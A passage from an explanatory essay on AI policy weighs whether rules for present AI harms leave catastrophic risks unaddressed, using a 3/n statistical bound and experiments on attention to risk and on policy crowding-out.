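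Critics can reply that rules for present harms mostly regulate the wrong systems. Even a simple program can cause such harms, for example by unfairly refusing someone a loan, but a catastrophe would more probably come from one of a few very capable models, perhaps before its release or in military use. The convention largely exempts both pre-release development and military use. A city council could meet every duty on its welfare software without making a dangerous model any safer.

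Audits for common harms also work differently from tests for rare ones. An auditor can compare how often a recruitment system rejects men and women, because it makes thousands of similar decisions. Catastrophes leave no such record. If a system has completed *n* independent, similar tasks without a disaster, the usual statistical rule puts the highest plausible chance of disaster per task, with 95% confidence, at about

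3 / *n*.

After a million safe tasks, the chance of a disaster on each task could still be as high as three in a million. If people used the system a billion times a day, that could mean up to 3,000 disasters a day. Regulators therefore also need direct tests of what a model can do, and evidence about how it behaves when it has an opportunity to cause harm.

### Does one concern crowd out the other?

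Researchers who study present harms fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. People who fear extinction worry that modest rules will reduce the pressure for stronger ones, just as the partial test ban of 1963 reduced the pressure for stronger limits on nuclear testing.

The best direct evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the fear that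 warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, at least over the few minutes such an experiment lasts. The experiments did not measure how ministers divide their time, and a summit can cover far fewer topics than a person can worry about.

Evidence for the second fear comes from climate policy. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could choose a much weaker measure, which enrolled households in green electricity plans unless they opted out. They seem to have hoped that the easy measure would spare them the expensive one. Governments might react the same way to a modest AI agreement, though nobody appears to have tested this.

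The later summits, in Paris and New Delhi, gave much more attention to investment, growth and access to AI, which both groups of critics could regard as a distraction. Discrimination and privacy did not become their main business, so the summits are not evidence that present harms displaced catastrophic ones. In the climate experiments, support for the tax recovered when the researchers explained how little the weaker measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Governments that sign a modest AI agreement could likewise state which dangers it leaves out and set a date for dealing with them.
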